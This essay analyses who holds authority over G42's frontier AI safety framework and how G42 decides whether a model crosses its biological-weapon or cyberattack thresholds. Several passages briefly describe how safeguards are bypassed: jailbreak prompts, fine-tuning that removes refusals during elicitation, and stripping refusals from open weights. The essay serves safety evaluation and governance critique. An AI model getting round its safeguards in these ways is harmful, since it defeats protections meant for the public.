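# Who decides on frontier AI safety at G42: the Frontier AI Governance Board and its responsible officers

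## G42, its safety framework and the five decisions to look for

G42 is a technology holding group from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It builds artificial intelligence models, owns the cloud business Core42 and is constructing a large data-centre campus that will run on US chips. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets out what the company will do if one of its models becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon or mount a destructive cyberattack. The Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of four G42 executives, oversees the framework. AI developers have issued such policies since September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of extracts from twelve companies' policies. All of them are promises that a company makes about its own conduct, so it matters who inside the company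 can hold it to them.

G42 trains large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Its framework provides for testing models made for one language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. The framework also discusses biological design tools, which are models that work with biological data such as protein sequences. G42 writes that it still needs safety measures for these tools, although researchers have done less work on their risks. This suggests that G42 builds such tools or expects to.

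Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. Its investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the US private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat. These details come from Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* and CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, neither of which identifies a controlling shareholder.

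That ownership may change. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department gave G42 licence-free access to the most advanced AI chips, but the arrangement lapses in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or wins renewed approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Export-control specialists could not tell EnterpriseAM whether "becoming a US company" would mean incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake, or perhaps setting up a separate unit under American control. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. The framework's chain of authority ends with G42's management, and a new majority owner could replace that management or have it rewrite the rules.

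### The Seoul commitments

G42's framework began as a pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations, including G42, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are voluntary and eight paragraphs long. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

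The signatories promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and to give specific examples. They would assess whether a model had crossed a threshold and how close it was to doing so. They would also write down in advance what they would do if a model crossed one, and would develop or deploy the model further only if they judged that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could bring its risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

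The promise on accountability is much weaker. Signatories agreed to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, but not to give any particular person or body the power to stop a release. A company could technically comply by assigning someone to write reports, although the promise not to deploy in the extreme case makes little sense unless someone can block a release.

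The commitments treat a signatory's home government as an outside party that can help define thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. G42's home government is the UAE's, whose national security adviser is also G42's chairman, so he could be part of this outside check on his own company. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders therefore has few obligations under the commitments until it catches up. G42 went further on one point by covering biological design tools, which are not general-purpose models and so fall outside that definition.

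The signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. G42 published its framework on 6 February, shortly before the summit opened. In its press release, G42 (2025) said the framework reinforced its commitment to the Seoul text and the Bletchley Declaration, a call for international cooperation on AI risk from the first summit in 2023. Four more organisations joined the original sixteen signatories, and by November 2025 eight of the twenty had still published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published policy includes G42 but not the Technology Innovation Institute, the other signatory from Abu Dhabi.

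G42 credits two outside nonprofits with support in drafting the framework. METR, based in the US, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. SaferAI, based in France, assesses how AI companies manage risk. Their help makes the design somewhat more credible, but it is not evidence that G42 follows the framework. METR notes in its public index of company frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that a listing is not an endorsement of a document's substance.

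### Thresholds and levels of protection

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. G42 calls these Frontier Capability Thresholds, and its framework sets two.

A model reaches the threshold for biological threats if it could enable a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating laboratory processes. It also reaches the threshold if it could help design new biological weapons that do substantially more damage than existing ones. A model reaches the threshold for offensive cybersecurity if it can automate powerful attacks, on secured or unsecured targets, "in a way that could cause critical damage".

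G42 has described this list in three slightly different ways. The framework defines thresholds only for biology and cyberattack. The press release adds risks from autonomous decision-making, and G42's website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions". The framework is the version to rely on, because that is where G42 attaches consequences to the thresholds. Several larger developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have thresholds for models that could automate AI research.

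G42 gives no figure for "critical damage", and "introductory biology experience" is also open to interpretation. Other texts are more specific. The policy of Magic, a US startup that makes coding models, specifies a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of finding new software vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Looser wording makes the outcome depend more on whoever applies it, although a qualitative definition can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and numbers like these are also hard to measure.

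For each threshold, G42 sets protections on two four-level scales. Deployment Mitigation Levels (DMLs) guard against misuse of a model available outside the company, including "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Security Mitigation Levels (SMLs) guard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The table combines the standards in the framework, as METR extracted them, with the example measures on G42's website.

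| Level | Deployment Mitigation Level (misuse) | Security Mitigation Level (theft) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities; no new safeguards | Minimal hazardous capabilities; no new safeguards; open-source release possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Examples: real-time monitoring, prompt filtering | Theft by a malicious person or organisation, state-sponsored ones included, is highly unlikely. Examples: access controls, simulated attacks |
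| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at jailbreaking or other misuse. Examples: adversarial testing, phased rollout | Security resists concerted attempts at theft with state support. Examples: encryption, access only with several people's consent |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Security resists concerted attempts at theft with state support |

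If G42 cannot reach the deployment level that a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. However, the framework is unclear about which level a model needs. G42 writes that once a model reaches a threshold, the company will update the framework with a more advanced threshold that calls for higher protections, such as DML 3 and SML 3. That implies that the two existing thresholds call for level 2. Yet G42 describes DML 3 as meant for models "approaching significant capability thresholds", which would require level 3 before a model reaches a threshold. The top two security levels have almost the same standard, and SML 3 is, if anything, worded more broadly, since it covers algorithmic secrets as well as weights. DML 2 includes advice on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons,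 for which G42 has no threshold. Someone at G42 has to resolve these ambiguities each time a model comes up for review.

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. G42 mentions possible open-source release only at SML 1. METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights. A user with a downloaded copy can remove the refusals, and the company cannot take the copy back. G42 has a stated interest in releasing models this way. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined the alliance. If G42 wrongly placed a model at level 1 and released its weights, the mistake would be close to irreversible.

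G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance structures, basic security protocols and capability definitions. In the next six, it would scale up operational safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An open-ended phase of continuous improvement and outside collaboration would follow. If the timetable ran from publication, the governance structures should have been in place by August 2025 and the last phase should have begun in February 2026. The first phase included capability definitions even though G42 had just published some in the framework, which suggests that it regarded those as provisional.

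### Five questions about authority

Between the end of a model's training and its release, a company with a framework like G42's has to take several decisions, and different people may take them. Five questions separate them:

1. Who measures the model? Someone chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. At Magic this is the engineering team, possibly with outside advisers, and it must tell the company's leadership and directors immediately if a model exceeds the benchmark scores in its policy.
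2. Who makes the threshold determination? This is the decision that a given model has, or has not, crossed a capability threshold. Test scores feed into it, but with definitions as loose as G42's they will rarely settle it.
3. Who approves release? Release approval is the decision that a model may go to people outside the company. Someone can accept that a model has crossed a threshold and still approve its release, on the ground that the safeguards are good enough.
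4. Who can overrule or halt? This covers the power to reverse an approval, to withdraw a model already in use and to stop training.
5. Who checks afterwards? An auditor, a regulator or an internal reviewer may examine whether the company followed its own rules.

A company can answer some of these clearly and leave others unanswered, and the gaps do the most harm when they come early. If nobody is responsible for determining that a model has crossed a threshold, no higher level of protection takes effect, and the person who approves release may never learn that there was a decision to make.

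For each question, it also matters what kind of power the person has. An adviser makes a recommendation that someone else may reject. At Microsoft, staff send an assessment of the model and a recommendation on deployment to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, and the officers or their delegates make the final decision. A decider can act on their own judgement. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has an unusually plain arrangement in which the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final authority over whether a product is safe and ready for customers.

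Someone with a veto can block a release but cannot order one. Google DeepMind's framework gives a similar power to "the appropriate governance function", which must find the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate before the company deploys a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. A positive finding does not oblige the company to launch. The company also cannot deploy the model if the governance function makes no finding. With only a right to object, the governance function would have to act to stop a release, which is a weaker protection if the objector is busy or poorly informed.

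The difference between advising and holding a veto matters when people disagree. An adviser who objects to a launch may leave a record of the objection, but the launch can still go ahead. If the objector has a veto, the launch waits until that person relents or is overruled. Formal power can also be a misleading guide to who decides, because whoever controls the flow of information shapes the outcome. At the South Korean internet company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions on AI risk, but a working group chooses which issues reach them.

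Companies often use verbs that don't specify any of these roles. NVIDIA writes that its risk teams have authority "to intervene" in decisions about product launches, which could mean that they hold a veto or only that they take part in the discussion. G42 has its board "oversee" frontier model operations and "review" risk assessments, which an adviser, a decider or the holder of a veto could each do.

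## Who sits on the board, what it must do and whom it answers to

G42's framework assigns the seats on the Frontier AI Governance Board by office, to the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. A seat should therefore pass to whoever takes over the job, but only if the job continues under a similar title. In a February 2025 press release, G42 named the members as Andrew Jackson, Adele O'Herlihy, Alexander Trafton and Martin Edelman. At least two of the four offices have changed since then, and it is uncertain who holds any of the seats now.

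| Office in the framework | Holder in February 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Responsible AI Officer | Andrew Jackson | Became Group Chief AI Officer in May 2025; left G42 in 2026; successor unclear |
| Head of Responsible AI | Adele O'Herlihy | Unclear; by February 2026 Fabrice Ciais was Group VP for Responsible AI |
| Head of Technology Risk | Alexander Trafton | Unclear |
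| General Counsel | Martin Edelman | Now a G42 board member and general counsel of G42 USA; Bashar AlRosan is the group's chief legal and compliance officer |

### The members

Jackson seems to have been the senior member. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) described him as leading the board. G42's own wording is less clear. Its press release lists all four members after the words "led by", and the framework's description of the board mentions no chair.

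Andrew Jackson has a doctorate in machine learning and worked for the data analytics firm Palantir before joining the business that became G42 in 2015, according to Middle East AI News' *Ex-G42 CAIO joins B Capital* (2026). When G42 published the framework, he was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that builds AI models. He became Group Chief AI Officer in May 2025 and still had that title in February 2026, when G42 (2026) quoted him on an agreement with the AI governance company Credo AI. He also oversaw governance for Stargate UAE, the OpenAI part of G42's data-centre campus, and worked with OpenAI on national AI strategies (B Capital, *Andrew Jackson*). He joined B Capital, a venture capital firm, in May 2026, and Axios' *New VC job* (2026) reported the appointment that July.

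It is not clear what happened to the role of Chief Responsible AI Officer when Jackson changed jobs in 2025. G42 may have given it to someone else, merged it into his new job or let it lapse. If Jackson kept leading the board, he did so for about a year while also being the executive working on G42's partnership with OpenAI, and the board lost its leader when he went to B Capital.

Edelman's seat is uncertain because the framework refers only to "our" General Counsel, which could mean either him or Bashar AlRosan, now the group's Chief Legal and Compliance Officer. G42's leadership page, *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI*, gives Edelman's title as "Board Member G42 & General Counsel, G42 USA". He is also a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings and has spent more than thirty years on mergers and acquisitions. AlRosan previously led legal, compliance, risk and audit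 work at the Abu Dhabi holding company ADQ, which is closer to what the board does.

O'Herlihy's and Trafton's current posts are unclear. The leadership page lists neither of their offices, but it covers only ten people at the top of the group, so it might leave out a head of department. The caption of a photograph from the Credo AI signing identifies Fabrice Ciais as G42's Group VP for Responsible AI (Mid-East.info, 2026). He may have taken over O'Herlihy's work, but the caption is not evidence that he sits on the board.

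The board may also have a new name. In October 2025 G42 described the frontier committee in almost the same words it had used for the board in February, and named no members. But in May 2026 the framework was still available for download on G42's website, with no mention of a revision on that page.

### The four duties

METR reproduces the framework's description of the board, which has four specific duties as well as the general task of overseeing frontier models. The general task includes reviewing "escalation decisions", which implies that someone below the board decides which problems to raise and the board reviews those choices afterwards.

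The board's first duty is to oversee the framework. It must make sure that G42 has designed the framework appropriately and carries it out effectively, and it must propose updates. In its description of the board, G42 does not say who adopts those updates. The RAI Executive Council, the top body in G42's wider Responsible AI (RAI) programme, most likely does. According to G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the council gives final approval to Responsible AI policies, and the framework is one of the programme's six policies and frameworks. As its duties are worded, the board could recommend the higher threshold that G42 has promised to add once a model reaches an existing one, but could not adopt it.

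The compliance duty consists of "routine reviews of G42's most capable models". Because the reviews are routine, the board can examine a model without waiting for an alarming test result, which is a strength. However, G42 sets no interval for the reviews in this passage, and "most capable" may exclude some models that the framework is meant to cover, such as a biological design tool that is dangerous but not among the most capable. A compliance review also checks whether staff did what the framework required, and reviewers cannot know which requirements applied unless someone has decided whether the model crossed a threshold.

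The board's clearest power is to investigate reports of possible non-compliance. It can open an inquiry without asking anyone, and it must pass material cases to the Executive Leadership Committee. The board also judges which cases are material, and G42 doesn't define the term where it sets out this duty. If a G42 company ran a model at DML 2 with its misuse monitoring switched off for a week, the board could treat this as a serious breach or as a lapse that the team had already fixed. If it took the milder view, it would not have to report the case to anyone above it.

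The board must develop an incident response plan that sets out the steps to take "in the event of non-compliance". Some serious incidents involve no breach of the rules. For example, a user might extract weapons advice from a model whose developers had done everything the framework asked. Whether G42's plan covers such a case depends on how the board writes it. The plan would also be a natural place to specify who can withdraw a model in an emergency, such as the board or the business unit that runs the model.

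G42 says the board's duties "include, but are not limited to" these four, so the board may do more. But an outsider could not complain that it had neglected an unlisted duty. None of the four is a duty to approve or refuse a release.

### The line to management and the directors

The passage requires only one upward report, to the Executive Leadership Committee about material non-compliance. A model crossing a capability threshold is not non-compliance if staff respond as the framework says they should. On this wording, the board could learn that G42 had built a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon and have no obligation to tell the committee. Amazon's testing team, by contrast, must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

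G42's description of the board's duties does not list the committee's members, but the ten people on the company's leadership page may give a rough idea of who they are. They include the group chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the heads of strategy, sales, accounting and marketing, as well as AlRosan. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42 International, has a mandate both to expand the group abroad and to strengthen its governance, compliance and risk functions. If these people are the committee, a report of a breach would go to a group in which those who sell the products outnumber those who check them. They might still act on it, since a scandal would hurt sales too, but they would be weighing the breach against a launch that some of them wanted.

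G42's directors can hold the chief executive to account, but the framework's description of the Frontier AI Governance Board includes no routine report to them. By contrast, Magic appoints a member of staff to report to its directors every quarter on how far it has implemented its policy and how its models score on the relevant benchmarks. Microsoft's framework is subject to internal audit and to oversight by the company's directors.

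G42 did describe a reporting line to its directors in October 2025, but it starts from the RAI Executive Council. The council gets its authority from the group chief executive and reports to "the G42 Board", making recommendations where appropriate. This duty comes at the end of a list that covers who has which role, who reports to whom, and whether staff have incentives to raise concerns. The duty may cover only those subjects and not what a particular model can do, but a broader reading is possible because the council also supervises the monitoring of AI systems. G42 added that the council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much.

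Information about a frontier model could reach the directors by this route, but it would have to pass through the RAI Team's staff and then the council, each of which would decide what to include. There may also be a shorter, informal route. If Edelman still sits on the governance board, he can tell his fellow directors what he learns there, but nothing in the passage requires him to.

One of those directors, Microsoft vice chair and president Brad Smith, comes from outside the group. He took the seat that came with Microsoft's investment, according to Middle East AI News' *Responsible AI Foundation launched by G42 and Microsoft*. He does not depend on G42 for his job, and Microsoft has a frontier framework with a more explicit approval process. A regular report to the directors would give him something to ask questions about. But Microsoft is also G42's business partner, so he is not disinterested.

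### A board of insiders

G42 wrote in its press release that the framework establishes "independent governance mechanisms", which may refer to the outside audits it promised in the same text. The phrase does not describe the board well, since all four members belonged to the company's management and one of them ran a business whose models the board would have to review.

Inception started as a research unit and turned to generative AI in 2023, according to an interview with Jackson in The Energy Year, *Industry-specific AI solutions from the UAE* (2025). It also sells AI products to businesses, including oil and gas companies. Its best-documented model is Jais, an Arabic-first language model it built with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the US chip company Cerebras. Inception says its family of open-source Arabic-first models is the most extensive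 in the Middle East and North Africa. These are general-purpose language models, the main kind the framework covers. Some are open, so G42 could not recall them after a mistake.

Inception also housed the Safety Evaluation Suite, the testing tools behind G42's public leaderboard of models' cyber, chemical and biological risks. So in February 2025, one company built the models and ran a set of safety tests, while its chief executive led the board that would review them. If O'Herlihy had suspected that Inception was breaking the rules, she would have been investigating a business run by the board's most senior member, who was probably her boss, judging by their titles. The passage on the board does not require members to step aside when a matter concerns their own business.

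The overlap was short. Ashish Koshy became Inception's chief executive in June 2025, about four months after G42 published the framework, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *The 100 NRIs* (2026). The conflict may never have mattered in practice, if none of Inception's models came near a threshold in that time. But G42 gave both of Jackson's titles in the same press release, so it evidently saw no difficulty in the arrangement.

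Insiders are useful on such a board because they know which models are in training, can see test results that would be dangerous to publish, and can meet at short notice. The four offices cover much of the knowledge a decision would need, including how the models work, how to protect their weights and what the law requires. Outside members would rely on the same people for most of their information. A chief executive may also give more weight to an objection from a general counsel than to one from an academic who visits four times a year.

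The main objection is that the members work for the management whose conduct they have to investigate. A member who opposed a valuable launch would still work for the people who wanted it and would need their support for the next promotion or budget. Insiders can also share a mistaken assumption without noticing, for instance that a regional developer's models are too far behind the leaders to be dangerous.

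The objection seems to me stronger than the defence, because insiders holding only some of the seats would still bring most of these advantages.

G42 could keep the board's existing expertise while adding one or two outside members or having the board report regularly to the directors. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Its signatories divide responsibility for managing a model's risks, overseeing that work and providing assurance that it is adequate among the directors or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams and any auditors. At G42, Jackson managed the risks of Inception's models and helped to oversee how the group managed them.

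Weak governance rules are common among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks, and the median score for risk governance was 20%. Combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion gives 75%, so much better rules exist, spread across different companies' documents. This gap was wider for governance than for any other dimension. One explanation in the study is that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still immature. Omissions in governance are therefore harder to excuse than omissions in risk analysis.

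### Votes, ties and personal responsibility

The passage on the board does not mention a quorum, a voting rule, a way to break ties or how often the members meet. G42 may have settled these points elsewhere, perhaps in internal terms of reference like those it wrote for the RAI Executive Council, which cover composition, reporting lines and meeting frequency.

The rules would matter a good deal because a board of four can split two against two. A tie would block a model if the company needed the board's approval to go ahead, but not if the company could go ahead unless the board objected. If the chair had a casting vote, Jackson would have decided any tie in early 2025, including one over a model from Inception.

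A quorum rule matters more now that the board's membership is uncertain. If G42 has not refilled Jackson's seat, at most three members remain, and without a quorum rule two of them could clear a model or close an investigation. With a quorum of four, the board could not act and the framework's routine reviews would stop until G42 made an appointment.

The passage also assigns every duty to the board as a whole and makes no single officer answerable. If a review did not take place, no one could tell from G42's rules whether the Head of Technology Risk or the General Counsel should have arranged it. Anthropic gives almost the same task, ensuring that its policy is well designed and properly implemented, to one designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. A shared duty does not lapse when one person resigns, and four people may catch an error that one would miss. But G42 could keep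 the board and still make its chair personally responsible for seeing that the reviews happen and that material breaches reach the Executive Leadership Committee. It could also publish the names of the current members on the framework's download page.

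## How G42 decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

G42 addresses whether a model has crossed a threshold in a passage on testing, which METR reproduces. The passage describes a sequence of tests in some detail. This decision is not among the board's four listed duties, and G42 does not specify which team runs the tests or who judges the results.

### Benchmarks, a presumption and in-depth tests

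G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their lifecycle to assess whether they are "approaching" a threshold, but sets no interval in that commitment. Microsoft repeats its first-stage assessment at least every six months, and Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold.

Testing starts with preliminary evaluations on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. G42 uses both open-source benchmarks, which anyone can run, and in-house ones, but it names none of them in this passage. One candidate for biology is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are less advanced than the leading ones, gives reference scores: 79% for a human expert, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for its GPT-4o.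 A high score shows that a model has some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but it doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through the whole process. A low score is easier to interpret, because a model that fails the basics is unlikely to manage the rest.

If a G42 model scores lower on relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside organisation's model "evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. The framework does not then require deeper testing of the G42 model.

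If the preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities", G42 conducts in-depth evaluations to assess whether the model has met the threshold. These include capability elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance. Testers may improve the prompts, let the model use tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Elicitation also bypasses refusals, since a model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it.

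G42 gives no other detail about the in-depth tests. Such tests elsewhere have included uplift trials, in which people without specialist training attempt a harmless stand-in for weapons work, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic ran these trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen.

The table covers the three steps as the framework describes them, with the one relevant addition from G42's October 2025 report.

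| Step | Who runs it | Who judges the result | Must anyone tell the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | "G42", no team specified | Not specified | No such rule |
| Presumption | Not specified; someone has to pick the benchmarks and the outside model | Nobody; the comparison of scores settles it | No such rule |
| In-depth evaluation | "G42"; since October 2025, "independent teams" for frontier models | Not specified | No such rule |

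In its October 2025 report, G42 describes a workflow in which staff pick out "high-risk, edge, and frontier models" and independent teams test them and document the results. G42 does not explain who these teams are or whom they are independent of. A new Model Repository stores the tests and risk assessments for every model under development, starting from the design phase. In the same workflow, business leaders set the acceptance criteria for AI systems. G42 may have meant only ordinary product standards, but if the criteria also cover threshold tests, the people who want to launch a model would also decide what counts as passing.

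The board can still find out about a result, because it reviews risk assessments and its routine reviews of the most capable models could cover their test scores. The frontier committee also receives the risk assessments of frontier models before development starts. But models go to the committee because someone has classed them as frontier or their use as sensitive, not because of a score. A developer who believes a model is unremarkable, and has a favourable benchmark comparison to support that belief, may never refer it to the committee.

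If the preliminary evaluations are inconclusive, G42 does more testing, but it doesn't specify whether inconclusive in-depth tests lead to stronger safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to treat a model as above a threshold if the company could not show that it was far enough below, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). METR's template has a similar default.

Suppose novices with a G42 model's help completed twice as many laboratory steps as novices without it, but still made mistakes that would ruin a weapon. Under Anthropic's rule, that result would probably have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. At G42, someone would have to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the framework does not assign that decision to anyone.

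### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an outside developer's model scores 64% on an open-source biology benchmark, and in-depth tests show that it is definitively below G42's biology threshold. G42 then runs the same benchmark on two of its own models.

| Model | Score | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside comparator | 64% | Sets the bar |
| G42 Model A | 58% | Below the bar, so G42 presumes that Model A is under the threshold and owes it no further tests |
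| G42 Model B | 66% | No presumption; in-depth tests follow unless G42's other preliminary results rule out hazardous ability |

Model B has not crossed the threshold. It scored two points higher than a model nobody considers dangerous, and it may well pass the in-depth tests. Model A has not passed a test of dangerous ability either. G42 inferred from one ranking that Model A doesn't need one, and would have inferred the same if it had scored 20% or 63%.

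A six-point gap between Model A and the comparator may be due to chance. If the benchmark has 100 questions, the standard error of each score (the typical size of its chance variation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/100, where p is the share of correct answers. This is about 4.9 points for Model A and 4.8 for the comparator. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6.9 points, which is more than the gap itself. Two equally able models would produce a gap this large in Model A's favour about one time in five. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

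METR's template deals with this by setting its cut-offs "significantly below" the scores of human experts and reference models, and a model must score below every cut-off to avoid further testing. G42's rule has no margin. With a margin of ten points, the cut-off in the example would be 54% and both G42 models would need further testing.

G42 also does not explain how to combine several benchmarks. Its rule uses the plural "relevant open-source benchmarks", which most naturally means that the model must score lower than the comparator on all of them. On that reading, if Model A scored 45% on a second biology test and the comparator scored 40%, Model A would lose the presumption unless someone decided that the second test was not relevant.

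In-house benchmarks raise a different problem, because G42 includes them in the preliminary evaluations but the presumption does not depend on them. If Model A did alarmingly well on one of G42's own tests, G42 would have reason both to presume the model safe and to test it in depth. The word "presumed" suggests that contrary evidence can overturn the presumption, but G42 does not say what evidence would be enough or who would weigh it.

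### The case for the presumption

In-depth evaluations are expensive because they need biologists, security specialists and, for uplift trials, volunteers and laboratory time. A company that releases many modest models would spend most of that money confirming that each was weaker than one somebody else had already tested. The inference behind the shortcut is also generally sound, since a model that knows less biology than a harmless one is probably harmless too.

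Anthropic has used a similar comparison. Under the policy that METR extracted in 2025, it first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. The signs were a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model's performance, or six months' worth of improvements in elicitation. A model that showed neither needed no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment. Anthropic had the full results for its earlier model and knew how its staff had obtained them, whereas G42 has to rely on what another company chose to publish.

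METR's template also lets a developer sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of one that testers have already evaluated and reported on. The resemblance is not surprising, because METR helped G42 draft its framework. In the template, the comparison is one argument in a written report, and an internal committee and an outside organisation make the final determination, whereas at G42 the comparison is enough by itself.

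*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. G42's rule avoids this problem because its comparator must be below a fixed threshold, so G42 could not use the presumption to justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's more dangerous one.

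### Where the presumption can fail

The result depends heavily on the benchmark, which G42's staff can choose without publishing a list in advance. Open-source questions and answers also circulate online and may end up in models' training data. If the comparator was trained on some of the answers, its 64% would overstate its ability. Its true level might be 55%, in which case Model A would still pass despite being the stronger model.

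A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as based on threat modelling, which is working out how someone could use a model to cause harm, usually with the help of experts in the field. General biology questions would miss most of what matters about a biological design tool, which may be able to propose a dangerous protein even if it can't answer a question in English. METR's template therefore excludes from its lighter set of tests any model specially trained on biological data. G42's framework covers these tools, but the presumption has no exception for them.

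English benchmarks are a particular problem for G42. An Arabic-first model could score badly on them because its English is weak, and so be presumed to pass even if it knows more biology than its score suggests. G42 writes that models made for a specific language "may" be tested in it, but does not require this. Suitable tests are also scarce. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. An outside model is therefore less likely to have a published Arabic score that G42 can compare with its own model's.

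Weak elicitation can understate a model's ability in any language. G42's promise of elicitation covers "such evaluations", which seems to mean the in-depth ones, so preliminary scores may come from a model with ordinary prompts and its refusals still in place. Settings can change a score a good deal. The 73.1% for o1-preview on ProtocolQA, for example, comes from taking the most common answer across 32 attempts. If a determined user could raise Model A from 58% to 68% with better prompts and some fine-tuning, 68% is the figure that matters. The presumption would still be reasonable if the comparator improved as much under the same treatment, but G42 does not require its staff to check this.

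The risk grows after release, especially with open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on biology papers. OpenAI matches its elicitation to the access users will have, so it fine-tunes a model before testing if it plans to release the weights. A comparator that stays on its developer's servers may never have been tested that way, so "definitively below" might be true of the closed model but a poor guide to an open one with a similar score. G42 also keeps changing its own models. In the October 2025 report, it credits QudraTech, its training programme for Emirati annotators, with adding 14 billion Arabic tokens (words or parts of words) to Jais. The phrase "throughout the model lifecycle" allows G42 to test again after such a change but does not specify when it must.

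Finding a comparator is harder than it was in February 2025, because leading developers now treat their newest models as above their own biology or cyber thresholds, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Even a model under a threshold may be a doubtful comparator. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a model that had reached neither of the cyber levels its developer tested for but had crossed the early-warning line for one of them, so it would be hard to describe it as "definitively" below.

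A finding that a model is below another company's threshold may not show that it is below G42's. G42's biology threshold covers a model that enables a near-beginner to develop a biological weapon. Amazon's is higher because it requires a model to enable a non-expert "to reliably produce and deploy" one, so a model could fall short of Amazon's threshold and still exceed G42's. Someone at G42 would have to read the outside evaluation closely to decide whether it tests for what G42's threshold covers.

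G42 can fall back on older models that are still clearly below the threshold. Their scores are lower, so more G42 models would exceed them and go on to in-depth testing. This is safer, but the shortcut would then save much less testing, which gives staff a reason to interpret "definitively" loosely when a launch is due.

Most of these faults would be easy to fix. G42 could require a margin and run both models at the same settings. It could withhold the presumption from biological design tools and from models whose weights it intends to publish, and have one named person sign each clearance. The board would propose such changes and the Executive Leadership Committee would approve them, under the framework's section on updates. The RAI Executive Council's final say over Responsible AI policies therefore appears not to extend to the framework. Neither the board nor the committee has to approve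 a choice of benchmark or comparator, because that does not change the framework's text.

### What G42 has published

G42 launched its public X-Risks Leaderboard, built on Inception's testing tools, on the day it announced the framework. It described the leaderboard as a way to put the framework into practice.

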